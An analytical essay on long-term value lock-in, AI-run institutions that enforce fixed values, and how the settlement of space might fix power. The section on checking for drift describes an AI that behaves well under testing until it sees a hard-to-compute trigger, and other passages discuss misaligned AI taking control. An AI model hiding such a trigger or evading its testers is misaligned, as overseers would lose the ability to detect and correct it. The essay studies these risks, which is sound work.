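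| Person created after the allocation | How to live within the owners' rules, and what to ask or trade for | Who owns all the matter, and why she exists | Legal rights, property or a vote |

The person on Earth has the widest choice, but only for a time. She can still send an order to a distant galaxy long after it is too late to save a nearby star. She also inherits Earth's variety of languages, species and political traditions, which would help her think of alternatives. But if Earth's governments had given up control of the transmitters, she might have no more influence over the probes than we have.

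The first settler may have more power over an untouched planet than anyone on Earth has ever had. A founder could remove most of that power by programming the machines to build before the settler was old enough to object. If the founder didn't, the settler would have the same duties to her successors that Brown Weiss assigns to us. The next generation's options would depend largely on a few people who might be too busy surviving to think about them.

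If the eight billion or so people alive today divided up the 20 billion galaxies that Ord estimates are within reach, each would get about two and a half, and everyone born later would start with none. How bad this would be for them depends mainly on whether anyone could change the allocation. Today, people born in countries where all the land has owners can still buy some, inherit it, or vote for taxes on it. Later generations would be much worse off if no sale, tax or vote could ever transfer a galaxy from one owner to another.

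Her position would be worst if the owners had created her as a tool. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use "sentient tools" for powerless beings made to do a job, such as digital minds that control robots or take part in experiments. They think these beings could greatly outnumber the powerful ones. If so, a description of the choices open to "future generations" might leave out nearly everybody. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also think a little concern from the owners could greatly improve the tools' welfare, but a tool that had a pleasant life might still have no say in it.

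### When predecessors design what their heirs want

The last heir's creators might also choose her preferences. If they made her love the one kind of life available to her and find forests dull, she would never miss the options they had closed off. Designed preferences can help preserve values for a very long time, but they make it harder to say whether she has lost anything.

On one view, she hasn't. In an article on what justice should distribute, E. A. Page describes welfarism, the theory that only welfare matters for its own sake, and that welfare is the satisfaction of a person's desires. A welfarist of this kind can't object to the narrowness of her life if all her desires are satisfied. Her creators could satisfy them by giving her what she wants or by making her want what she already has, and the second might take far fewer resources.

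Barry's theory is partly a response to this problem. He argues that we owe later people equal opportunity rather than satisfied preferences because people can adapt to a damaged environment. Someone who has never heard birdsong may not want to hear it. This is a good reason not to treat an heir's contentment as proof that her inheritance was fair, especially if her creators chose her desires directly.

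But opportunity isn't enough either. The creators could leave her an untouched planet and full permission to live there, knowing that she would never want to go. She would formally have the option, just as the council in the opening section had a power of repeal that it would almost certainly never use. She seems to lack the ability to form her own idea of a good life, which the teaching outline of Barry's essay describes as essential to human beings. The outline also calls it presumptuous and unfair to pre-empt later people's choices. A designer who fixed an heir's idea of a good life would pre-empt her choices even if every option stayed open.

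No child chooses her first desires. Genes, parents and culture shape them, and leaving them to chance wouldn't make her freer. But ordinary parents have limited control, because their children meet other people, read books their parents disapprove of and often come to disagree with them. A designer with enough skill could prevent all of that.

The heir can be predictable and still be free. We can predict that a sane person won't eat gravel, and this doesn't restrict her, because she has good reasons not to. The heir's freedom depends on whether she would respond to a good reason to change her mind. If she loved her computer world because she had compared it with the alternatives, she would be making a choice. If nothing she could learn would affect her view, the alternatives would be useless to her.

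Letting her deliberate wouldn't help if her creators had limited what she could conclude. Another commenter on *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* imagines machines built to fill the universe with paperclips. They might pause for a long reflection on whether the paperclips should be green or blue, or whether to make staples instead, and sincerely act on the result. An observer who saw only that they had reflected before expanding might wrongly conclude that the important questions were still open.

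If designed heirs approved of their values, that would be weak evidence that the values were good, because their creators could have made them approve of bad values too. Their approval would be stronger evidence if they had been able to disapprove and if some of them, with the same information, had done so.

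## Could values or institutions stay fixed for millions of years?

Founders who designed heirs to share their values would still have to protect those values from accidents, new ideas and enemies. No human institution has managed this for even 10,000 years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it feasible for millions of years. On their account, a determined ruling power could store whole minds that hold its values, correct errors in the stored copies, give every essential job to AI systems, check those systems for drift, and stop any rival from growing strong enough to interfere. They say much less about whether any power would choose to do this.

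### Storing values as minds

A written constitution preserves its writers' words, but readers disagree about how to apply them to cases the writers never imagined. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of the Bible, whose writers didn't record enough of their views for anyone to work out what they would have thought about the dilemmas that new technologies create.

A stored mind could answer such questions. If engineers learn to run a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, the founders could store copies of their own minds. Otherwise, they could train an AI by discussing many borderline cases with it. Later officials would start up a fresh copy of the stored mind, describe the new situation and ask for a ruling. MacAskill compares this to letting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton interpret the US Constitution.

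The method would work equally well for a commitment to democracy, reverence for a particular religion or obedience to one small group. The argument gives no reason to expect good values to last longer than bad ones, which is why it makes early choices so important.

Stored data slowly picks up errors, and the simplest protection is to keep several copies of each bit and use the majority value. If each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of five about once in 100 million. More efficient codes can make errors in long messages arbitrarily rare with only a fixed proportion of extra storage. A similar method works for running programs. The computer's owner splits a program into parts, runs each part on several machines and passes on the most common answer. A calculation that would otherwise take w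 steps then takes roughly w log w, which is manageable even for very long calculations.

### Ten copies for a billion years

The institution would also keep copies in different places, because no code can recover data from a computer destroyed in a fire. Suppose it has ten copies, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any century, independently of the others. At the end of each century, the institution replaces any copy that failed. It loses everything only if all ten fail in the same century, which has a probability of 0.01^10, or 10^-20. A billion years contains 10^7 centuries, so the chance of total loss over a billion years is about 10^-13, or one in 10 trillion.

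This tiny number depends on the replacements and on the failures being independent. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Result |
|---|---|
| Nobody replaces failed copies | All ten are gone after about 29,000 years, on average |
| Each century also brings a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that destroys all ten | More than a 99.99% chance of total loss within a billion years |
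| Every thousand years, an enemy attacks all ten at once, with an even chance of destroying each | About a 62% chance of total loss within a million years |

Extra copies would help very little against a disaster that destroys all of them. To have a 99 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, the institution would have to keep the risk of such a disaster below about one in a billion per century.

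Natural disasters would threaten an institution run by machines less than they threaten human civilisation. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Ord's estimate that such disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance of ending human civilisation this century. If they were as likely to destroy every copy of the institution, it would last only about a million years on average. But the worst effect of a large asteroid or volcanic eruption is dust that blocks the Sun and kills plants, and machines running on nuclear power or stored fuel could wait for the dust to settle. They wouldn't catch human diseases either. Copies around other stars would survive even the loss of the Earth.

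Intelligent attackers are more dangerous, because they can look for a weakness that all the copies share. Without destroying anything, they might secretly alter the master copy that the institution uses for replacements, so that ordinary failures would gradually swap every sound copy for an altered one. The institution could compare all its copies before making a new one, but then the attackers would target the machinery that compares them. Finnveden and his co-authors say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need, since centralised power might make a single hack a worldwide problem.

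### Replacing soldiers and officials

Rulers have always depended on people with aims of their own. An army can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a tax office can stop collecting. If AI systems did these jobs, the institution they served would need them to be competent and never to undermine it on purpose.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this is easier than the usual alignment problem of making advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. AI of roughly human ability would be enough. A dominant institution could also ban competing systems, so it could use slow and expensive safety methods. And its AI systems wouldn't have to share its values exactly. For example, a system enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction could judge some unusual cases differently from its creators, as long as it stopped flagrant violations and mostly didn't interfere with normal life.

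Nobody knows how to build systems this reliable yet. Finnveden et al. wrote in 2023 that people understood less about how to predict and control advanced AI than about how to predict and control humans. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) points out that current methods treat human feedback as something AI can't influence. Finnveden et al. expect misaligned AI to end up in charge if developers keep building more capable systems without ever solving the problem. The founders then couldn't lock in their own values, though something else might still be locked in.

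### Checking for drift

Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but the program may be designed to learn. An AI that runs a society has to learn about new inventions and new kinds of people, and its goals may change in the process. For example, its founders might have told it to give every citizen one vote. If citizens later learned to copy themselves and merge again, it would have to decide what "one citizen" meant, and its answer could change who governs.

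The institution could limit this by returning its AI systems to a tested earlier state as often as possible. If a system needed years of experience to do its job, less experienced copies could supervise it. For an important decision, the institution could start many copies of the original mind, give them the evidence in different orders, and let them discuss it and vote.

Voting works well against random drift. If each of nine copies has an independent 10 per cent chance of reaching the wrong verdict, the majority will be wrong only about once in 1,100 decisions. But if one misleading argument would fool any copy that heard it, all nine would vote the wrong way. The same weakness caused the failure in the storage example, and it's harder to remove here since the copies are useful because they are alike.

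The institution could also test its AI systems in simulated emergencies, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention that an AI might pass these tests by behaving well until it saw the prime factors of some enormous number. The AI could easily check the factors by multiplying them, but the testers couldn't find them to include in a test. To catch such an AI, the testers would have to inspect its internal workings, and nobody yet knows how far that will be possible in systems as capable as AGI.

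It may also be unclear what counts as drift. If an experienced AI disagrees with a reset copy, the experienced AI may have been corrupted or may have learned something true. A cautious institution could treat every such disagreement as corruption and ban the argument that caused it. It could even stop all philosophy, or all technological progress, to avoid having to apply its values to anything new. A regime that stopped technological progress too early might never develop the means to leave the Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable.

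Resetting and interrogating the AI systems could also be cruel, because it might harm them on a vast scale if they were conscious. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that an unscrupulous ruler might use these methods anyway.

### Keeping rivals weak

The last step assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power. It would have to stop anyone from building weapons that could destroy it everywhere, forming a rival power, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. At the extreme, it could assign an AI to watch every person all the time.

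Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent as much computing power as a human brain probably has. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or roughly seven times the output of the world economy. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. Another decade of that would cut the annual cost to between $2 trillion and $120 trillion, and AGI might make the economy much larger. They think far less surveillance would probably be enough, since people can't do much harm if the institution doesn't rely on their work and they have no access to powerful weapons.

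They are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely. Over a trillion years, it might meet aliens or some physical event that nobody has predicted. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable that long, and that their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent. This is the probability that such a society is possible, not that anyone will build one. Even a perfectly loyal institution would end when it ran out of usable energy. They are least sure about keeping the AI systems loyal, since they can't rule out every source of drift.

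### Immortal rulers and lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill adds several other ways values could last. One is that rulers might stop dying. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Biological rulers might also live indefinitely if medicine could stop ageing.

Rulers who did die could design successors who agreed with them. MacAskill points out that a dictatorship over people designed to agree with it wouldn't need surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when older scientists die and a new generation grows up with better ideas. If morality advances in the same way, then even without a dictator, parents who could choose their children's moral views might stop moral progress without meaning to.

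People might also alter their own minds. A believer could make himself permanently certain of his religion, or a party member could prove her loyalty by making herself incapable of disloyalty. Some of these changes would also remove any wish to reverse them, as when someone chooses to obey a teacher and to want to go on obeying.

At technological maturity, when nearly every possible technology has been invented, nobody could upset the existing order with a new invention. Very capable AI could also help rulers plan better, so they would be less likely to lose power by mistake.

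A regime wouldn't need all of this from the start. MacAskill describes a world government that is very likely to hold power for ten years and uses that time to secure the next twenty. It then uses those twenty years to secure another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After 17 such stages, the government would have lasted more than a million years.

Whether it got that far would depend on how quickly the risk fell. If it had a 10 per cent chance of losing power at every stage, it would have about a 17 per cent chance of completing 17 stages, and its chance of lasting forever would be zero. If the risk started at 10 per cent and halved at each stage, it would have about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever. Because each stage is twice as long as the one before, the risk per year would have to fall to a quarter of its previous level at each stage for the risk per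 stage to halve.

Many rulers would probably want to try. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect AGI to speed up technology and politics so much that a ruler might face centuries' worth of upheaval in a single lifetime. Even a ruler who only wanted to survive would then need a very stable regime, and making it last much longer might take little extra effort. Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, adds that open societies keep getting chances to choose lock-in, and that a few years under a government that wanted it could be enough to make it permanent (*Weak point in "most important century"*, 2021). If a society had a 1 per cent chance each century of entering a state it could never leave, it would almost certainly have done so within 100,000 years. But the chance per century might fall if people learned to guard against lock-in.

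### Why past regimes fell

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compares society to molten glass that people can still shape but that may soon set. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, calls this picture contentious. History so far seems to count against it, because powerful people have often tried to fix the future and nearly always failed, as Hitler did with his "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years.

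Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that past regimes fell for reasons that AGI could remove. Foreign armies defeated some, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Others fell to coups, which need soldiers to support them or at least not to intervene. Technology also changed people's values, as when printing helped Protestantism spread.

It's less clear how much the deaths of rulers mattered. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. If that is right, ending aging would do little by itself to stabilize a regime, and most of the stability would have to come from loyal AI and the absence of rivals.

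Robin Hanson makes a similar objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022). Cities, firms and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, but their values often change a lot. People also change their values within one lifetime. Software doesn't die either, he says, but it "consistently rots".

Firms and cities are weak evidence about whether the values of an institution run by AI would stay fixed, since they keep replacing their staff with people who have different values. Human minds are better evidence, because one person's values can change over time. Finnveden and his co-authors reply that evolution probably gave humans goals that shift with age, hunger and social pressure, and that designers could leave this out of an AI. But people also change their minds when they hear a new argument, and an AI that couldn't might do its job badly.

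Old software usually stops working because the systems around it change while its code stays the same. That suggests an institution with perfectly preserved values would still have to either update them or stop the rest of the world from changing. Preventing change would be much easier for a power with no competitors.

Hanson also doubts that any power will get into that position. He thinks MacAskill offers only one scenario that could lead to it, in which a single AI quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity, and he considers that unlikely. Finnveden and his co-authors don't need this scenario, because they assume that most of the world's powers agree to set up the institution. In his 2025 essay, MacAskill does rely on something like it, because he expects growth to accelerate so fast that a small lead could become decisive. Hanson adds that even a power that ruled the Earth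 would have to compete with aliens in about a billion years. That counts against permanent lock-in, but not against lock-in lasting millions of years.

Karnofsky agrees that technology seems less likely to remove competition than any other source of change. Competition might end if one power gained an enormous lead, if the major powers divided up the galaxy and kept to the agreement, or if space settlements proved much easier to defend than to attack. He is "far from confident" about all this, and counts lock-in among the weakest parts of his case that this may be the most important century in history.

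If competition continued, the long-run future might still be predictable. Hanson describes a world in which population grows until everyone has to work almost all the time to survive. Karnofsky thinks the hardest-working and most aggressive digital beings might then fill most of the galaxy. Their values could last as long as the competition did, even if nobody had chosen those values or was enforcing them.

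### Would careful thinkers reach the same values?

Early choices would also matter less if everyone who thought long enough reached the same conclusions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that this could happen if there are moral facts that any careful thinker would discover. It could also happen if thinkers in distant parts of the universe had reason to act on a compromise between their values, hoping that others who reasoned the same way would do so too. Institutions that took philosophy seriously could then end up behaving similarly despite starting with very different values. Only institutions that refused to investigate certain questions could keep their original values.

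For convergence to reassure us, the people who gain power first would also have to be willing to keep thinking. It is easy to imagine them refusing, since a ruler who fears losing an argument can ban it. MacAskill expects dictators to be worse than average at this, because they would face no pressure to justify their views and could avoid hearing opposing ones.

People can also converge on something false. Qiu and colleagues model how this might happen when people learn from an AI that has learned from them. In the model, each user gathers evidence about an unknown number and consults the AI, which combines all the users' beliefs. The users treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own opinions. The AI then learns from their new beliefs, so everyone counts the same evidence again.

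With N − 1 users and one AI, this loop amplifies opinions if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1, where λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI. A value of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. With 100 users, the loop amplifies opinions if both values are just over 0.1. Above the threshold, confidence in the shared opinion grows exponentially, while the users' own evidence grows only in proportion to time. Early errors therefore become permanent, and the group has zero chance of ever settling on the true number. At or below the threshold, the group reaches the true number.

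Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process in ordinary language, using 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model. The copies started with different opinions taken from an internet debating forum. They consulted another copy, which they treated as an expert even though its views came from theirs. Over 200 rounds, their opinions converged near one extreme on all four topics, which included population decline and the legacy of a Supreme Court judge.

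To look for the effect among real people, they used 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models on a public website over about a year. They measured how diverse the concepts in users' messages were and checked whether the trend turned suddenly downwards when the site switched to a newer version. For concepts about morality, politics or religion, their main measure turned downwards at all three switches they could test.

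Other results were mixed. The diversity of these concepts fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six versions of the analysis showed a decline in diversity, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The researchers say they don't know why the declines occurred and call the evidence preliminary.

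A year of conversations can't show that a belief would last a century, let alone a million years. The theorem covers unlimited time, but it assumes that people never stop trusting the AI and never realise that they're counting evidence twice. The simulated people also received no new evidence that might have corrected them. Still, the study shows how views might narrow without anyone planning it. This narrowing could matter for much longer if people then built the resulting views into an institution of the kind Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. The model also suggests that supervisors in such an institution might mistake repeated opinions for independent checks if they learned from one another.

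### Would the difference wash out?

Even if an institution could last a very long time, our efforts to influence it might make no lasting difference. The philosopher Christian Tarsney developed a way to analyse this in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). Suppose somebody tries to put the world into a better state, hoping it will stay there when it would otherwise have stayed in a worse one. Later events, which Tarsney calls exogenous nullifying events, could cancel the difference, either by ending the better state or by bringing it about even if that person had done nothing.

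If events that nullify the difference between a better and a worse state occur at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that the difference survives for t years is e^(−rt). If the better state is worth an extra v each year, the total expected gain is v/r. If civilisation is spreading through space, the extra value per year may instead grow as kt³, because the settled volume grows with the cube of time. The expected gain is then 6k/r⁴. Halving r doubles the gain for a civilisation of constant size, but multiplies it by 16 for one that keeps expanding.

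The answer therefore depends heavily on the chance that r is very low. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that r is one in 10,000 per year and a 1 per cent chance that it is one in a million. For a civilisation of constant size, each possibility contributes about half of the expected gain. For an expanding civilisation, the 1 per cent possibility contributes all but about a millionth.

According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, Tarsney uses this model to ask whether a donor would do more good by spending $1 million on preventing pandemics that might end civilisation or on public health in poor countries, where it would provide about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. In a talk on the paper, Tarsney says the case for trying to influence the far future mostly holds, but may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Some people think it is unreasonable to base decisions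 on such small probabilities.

The arguments about AGI and lock-in are reasons to think that r could be extremely low and might fall as a regime became more secure. But a stable institution doesn't by itself guarantee a lasting difference. A treaty protecting digital minds might never lapse once signed, for example, but if the world would otherwise have adopted the same treaty after a thousand years on average, signing it now would make a difference for only about a thousand years. The difference would last for millions of years only if the world would otherwise have gone without the treaty for that long.

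MacAskill replies to people who think that the effects of everything except extinction fade over time. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would probably build a civilisation. Anyone who thinks it is good to prevent human extinction therefore has to judge that this civilisation wouldn't be much better than ours. Someone willing to make that comparison has little reason to refuse to compare two possible human governments.

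He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans. It is as if three equally important coin tosses decided how good the future is, and one of them landed before 2100. The estimate is a personal judgement, not a calculation, and it depends on his view that AGI will probably arrive this century and lead to explosive growth.

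## What would the settlement of space fix in place?

The ruling power in the previous section could last only if it kept every rival weak. If whoever first occupied a star could hold it against any attacker, settling space might fix the distribution of power without that effort. Settlement might instead keep power contested, as independent groups left in many directions and competed until the future took a form none of them had wanted.

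### Why the first owners might stay owners

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill borrows the term "defence dominance" from international relations. It means that holding territory is much easier and takes far fewer resources than conquering it, so weak powers can survive beside strong ones. Past periods of defence dominance ended when somebody found a better way to attack, as when cannon brought down castle walls and tanks crossed trenches. A civilisation at technological maturity would have no such inventions left to make, so if defenders had the advantage then, they would keep it.

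Without conquest, a star could pass to a new owner only through sale, gift or inheritance. MacAskill expects some transfers, but thinks the final distribution of stars would still depend heavily on the initial one. Latecomers would also have little to offer in exchange, since an owner with a galaxy and mature technology could make almost anything for herself.

Defence dominance would fix who owned the stars, but not how the owners used them. An owner with secure borders could still reform, decay or change her mind, though no outsider could force her to.

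The rule for the first allocation would therefore matter a great deal, and every rule favours somebody. "Finders keepers" favours whoever has the best launchers and AI systems at the time. Something like this rule already applies near Earth. The Space Review describes low Earth orbit as a finite resource that richer countries have largely filled, and the Belfer Center's *New space race* predicts that the first arrivals at strategic places such as the Moon's south pole will gain influence over who uses them later. An auction favours whoever is richest on the day of the sale, even if they became rich only recently.

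Whether a planned allocation would be fairer depends on what the planners decide to count. If the 193 members of the United Nations split the 20 billion reachable galaxies equally, each member would get about 100 million. Tuvalu has some 10,000 people, so each would have roughly 140,000 times as much as each citizen of India.

Equal shares per person would favour whoever could multiply fastest. The Foresight Institute's *Space development property rights legal considerations* warns that people might breed or migrate to claim more of a dividend from space unless everyone were counted at a single instant. Digital people could copy themselves overnight. A single early count would prevent this but leave out everyone born later.

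Current law settles little of this. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids nations from claiming territory in space, but lawyers disagree about whether companies may own what they mine there. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025) defends the treaty as a rare form of common ownership. *Exploring New Frontiers in Space Policy and Property Rights* (2021), a chapter of the US Economic Report of the President, argues that people need property rights before they will invest in space. That is a good reason to let a company keep the metal it mines, but a poor reason to let it keep a galaxy forever, because launching probes to settle the galaxy would cost a tiny fraction of its value.

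### Turning a temporary lead into a permanent one

Who controls other star systems might be decided before anyone leaves the solar system. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country leading in AI could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. He argues that AGI could accelerate growth, because a bigger economy could build more AI systems and robots, which would make it bigger still. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration.

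In his simplest model, an economy that starts at size Y₀ grows to Y₀/(1 − kY₀t) after t years, where k sets the pace. Suppose that two economies don't trade and start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output, and that k is set so that the larger one's output becomes infinite after 30 years. The larger economy's share rises to 67 per cent after 15 years, 86 per cent after 27 and 98 per cent about four months before the 30 years are up. No real economy could follow this curve all the way, but following it for a while would be enough to leave its rival far behind.

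However, trading partners grow together. A country, alone or with allies, would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the others by cutting off trade with them. The United States produces about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent.

Davidson is less sure that the leader could keep its technology to itself. American companies would earn the most from AI by selling its services to places that already had workers and factories, such as Germany, and the new robots would then be in Germany. To prevent that, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks secrets would be much easier to keep once AI systems did all the research, because no human would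 know anything worth telling a spy. But a foreign customer could still take a robot apart. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology.

Space matters to this argument because nobody owns the sunlight that misses the Earth. On Earth, sunlight falls on every country's land, so countries that had fallen behind could catch up once the leader ran out of new technology. Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10^13 watts. The sunlight that reaches the Earth is about 9,000 times as much, enough for energy use to double 13 times, and the Sun's whole output is about 2 billion times greater again, enough for another 31 doublings.

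Davidson imagines that the United States temporarily produces 90 per cent of world output and claims 90 per cent of the solar system's resources. It could then keep those resources even after everyone else's technology had become just as good.

He leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of output could take more than 60 per cent of the resources. Jordan Stone, who writes about the governance of space, gives a reason to think it could. In his rough model, each batch of solar collectors helps to power the next, so a competitor who starts four years late has to invest about 80 times as much to catch up. The leader could also put collectors closer to the Sun and shade a rival's.

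### Who can leave the Earth

For now, rockets are the only way to reach space. SpaceX has launched more than 80 per cent of the world's mass to orbit every year since 2023, according to its stock-market prospectus, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *SpaceX has a monopoly — but that’s not a problem* (2026). The notes to Forethought's podcast *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), with Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack, suggest that the American share could reach about 99 per cent once SpaceX's new Starship rocket is flying.

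The podcast discusses whether the United States could use this lead to lock rivals out of space altogether. Rivals might respond by jamming or hacking American satellites, firing lasers from the ground or attacking launch sites. The podcast also covers whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build that capability but hold back from using it.

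The power might not belong to the American government, either. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a government loses bargaining power when it depends on a single supplier. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge describes research warning that such dependence could become irreversible.

A leader might also try to block other people's rockets with debris, although this looks difficult. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) estimates that a rocket leaving Earth today has about a 1 in 2 million chance of a collision that ends its mission, because it crosses the crowded orbits in about eight minutes. In a pessimistic case where satellites collide and their fragments destroy other satellites, about 78 per cent of launches would still succeed.

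Someone could make the problem worse by deliberately releasing particles about a millimetre across. By the formula in the same essay, 6,000 tonnes of them, nearly three times the mass that SpaceX put into orbit in 2025, would cause an average of one collision per launch, and about 37 per cent of rockets would get through. The calculation assumes that any hit is fatal, so shielding would let more rockets through. The attacker would also have to keep replacing particles as they fell into the atmosphere. *Could space debris block access to outer space* adds that there could be much better ways to block launches.

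Control of launches would matter mainly at the start. Once factories on the Moon or asteroids could build most of what they needed, little material would have to come from Earth. But if industry in space grew exponentially, even a few years of exclusive access might provide a decisive lead.

### Which stage would decide the outcome?

Stone divides the contest for the long-run future into three stages. In the first, someone might gain control of the Earth, probably through the most powerful AI or through self-copying machines. If nobody does, someone might gain control of the Sun's energy. If several powers still remain, they compete for the galaxy. He guesses that the first stage determines about 70 per cent of the long-term future, the second about 30 per cent, and the third almost nothing.

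He thinks the third stage matters so little because anyone who wants the stars should take control of the Sun first. Someone who launched straight for the nearest star would have much less energy, and whoever controlled the Sun could interfere with the lasers that pushed the spacecraft. The energy figures support him, at least for today's economy. Even with perfect efficiency, accelerating one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-tonne fusion probes to 80 per cent of light speed would take about 9 × 10^20 joules, well over a year of humanity's present energy use.

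But an economy a thousand times larger could supply that energy in about half a day, while still using far less than the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Some groups could therefore leave while control of the Sun was still contested. The first two stages might also overlap, because the self-copying factories that could surround the Sun with collectors could also transform industry on Earth. No country that had them would wait to use them.

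Stone's percentages are personal guesses, and they depend on growth being fast enough to turn a small lead into dominance. If technology spreads as easily as Davidson fears it might, several powers could reach the end of the second stage together. Much would then depend on the third stage, including whether any of them could hold what they took.

### How easily could a star system be defended?

Suppose an attacker lives 100 light-years from her target. She sees it as it was a century ago, and her weapons need at least another century to reach it, so her plans are at least 200 years out of date when the weapons arrive. She then waits another century to learn whether they worked. Meanwhile, the defenders can rebuild or bring back ships they hid outside the system. For reasons like these, Stone guesses that a mature star system could hold out against an attacker with five times its resources,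 and perhaps twenty times.

Transport also favours the defender. A kilogram moving at 99 per cent of the speed of light has about 5.5 × 10^17 joules of kinetic energy, and the attacker has to supply all of it. Smelting a kilogram of aluminium takes about 5 × 10^7 joules. The attacker would therefore use about ten billion times as much energy to deliver a kilogram of equipment as the defender would use to smelt a kilogram of metal locally.

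An attacker who only wants to destroy, however, wastes none of that energy. The same kilogram would hit with the force of about 130 megatons of TNT. Attackers might therefore find it easy to wreck a star system but nearly impossible to occupy it. A power that could wreck its neighbours could demand payment from them, so ownership would be much less secure than the difficulty of conquest suggests.

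The defenders might also get very little warning. If a projectile crosses 100 light-years at 99 per cent of light speed, the light from its launch arrives about a year before it does. At 99.9999 per cent, the warning is less than an hour, and a laser beam gives none. Defenders would therefore have to keep clouds of dust or other shields in place permanently.

Young settlements would be weaker still. Stone thinks attackers would have the advantage for roughly the first 20 years, before the settlers had built many collectors. If two probes reached a star a few months apart, the first might have nothing to defend its claim with. Whoever won that early fight would then gain lasting control of the star, regardless of the rules for allocating it.

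Even for a mature system, a defender's advantage of five to one doesn't protect the owner of one star from the owner of a hundred, who could attack with the output of six stars and use the remainder to guard their own. Several owners could also combine against one. Holdings might therefore become more unequal unless the smaller owners formed alliances, which would be difficult when a call for help took decades to arrive.

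An attacker might not need weapons, because a message can carry malicious software or a very persuasive argument. Settlers could protect themselves by ignoring all signals, but then they would learn nothing from anyone elsewhere.

The case for defence dominance is stronger between galaxies than between neighbouring stars. Any attacker would rely on information millions of years old, and each galaxy could draw on billions of stars to replace its losses. But that helps only if each galaxy is under one power or internally at peace.

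### An outcome that nobody chose

If many independent powers settled space, they might never again all be able to agree on anything. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), which proposes putting an AI guard on every departing spacecraft, calls this "galactic anarchy". If one power conquered another's galaxy, the neighbours might not hear about it for millions of years, and each would prefer to leave the punishment to others.

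Private bargains would also be hard to verify. In the essay's example, someone on Earth and someone in the Andromeda galaxy each promise to run the kind of digital minds that the other values. From a distance, a computer full of one kind of mind would look much the same as a computer full of another. If the partner in Andromeda cheated, the one on Earth would keep her side of the bargain for more than 2 million years before she could find out.

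Competition might then settle questions that nobody could agree on. Robin Hanson makes the best-known argument for this in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), which is about how settlers would behave at the edge of an expansion. Whatever most settlers want, those at the frontier are descended from the ones who got there first, so each new star goes to a lineage that moved on quickly and put much of its resources into further launches. Settlers who stayed to build something worthwhile are behind the frontier, where no empty stars are left.

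Suppose stars are 10 light-years apart and every lineage travels at 99 per cent of light speed. A patient lineage spends 1,000 years at each star, and a hasty one spends 100. After 100 stars, the patient lineage has taken about 101,000 years and the hasty one about 11,000. Even if only one settlement in a thousand was hasty at first, the descendants of hasty settlements could claim nearly everything beyond the first few stars.

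The race would also encourage settlers to spend more and more energy on tiny gains in speed. The table gives a spacecraft's kinetic energy as a multiple of mc², the energy equivalent of its mass, and leaves out the energy needed to slow down.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Kinetic energy (multiple of mc²) | Time to cross 1,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3 | 1,111 years |
| 99% | 6.1 | 1,010 years |
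| 99.9% | 21.4 | 1,001 years |
| 99.99% | 69.7 | 1,000.1 years |

Raising a spacecraft's speed from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent of the speed of light more than triples the energy required and shortens the trip by less than a year. The time saved hardly matters to the civilisation as a whole, but it can win a star for a competitor who would otherwise arrive second.

How much a race to settle space would waste depends on how fast settlers could extract energy from a star, which the Forethought essay describes as very uncertain. If they could only collect its light, they would waste little, because a star loses so little of its mass by shining. They could waste most of a star only if they could take it apart and turn its matter directly into energy. The race might cause a bigger loss by leaving most of the stars to settlers who cared only about getting more of them.

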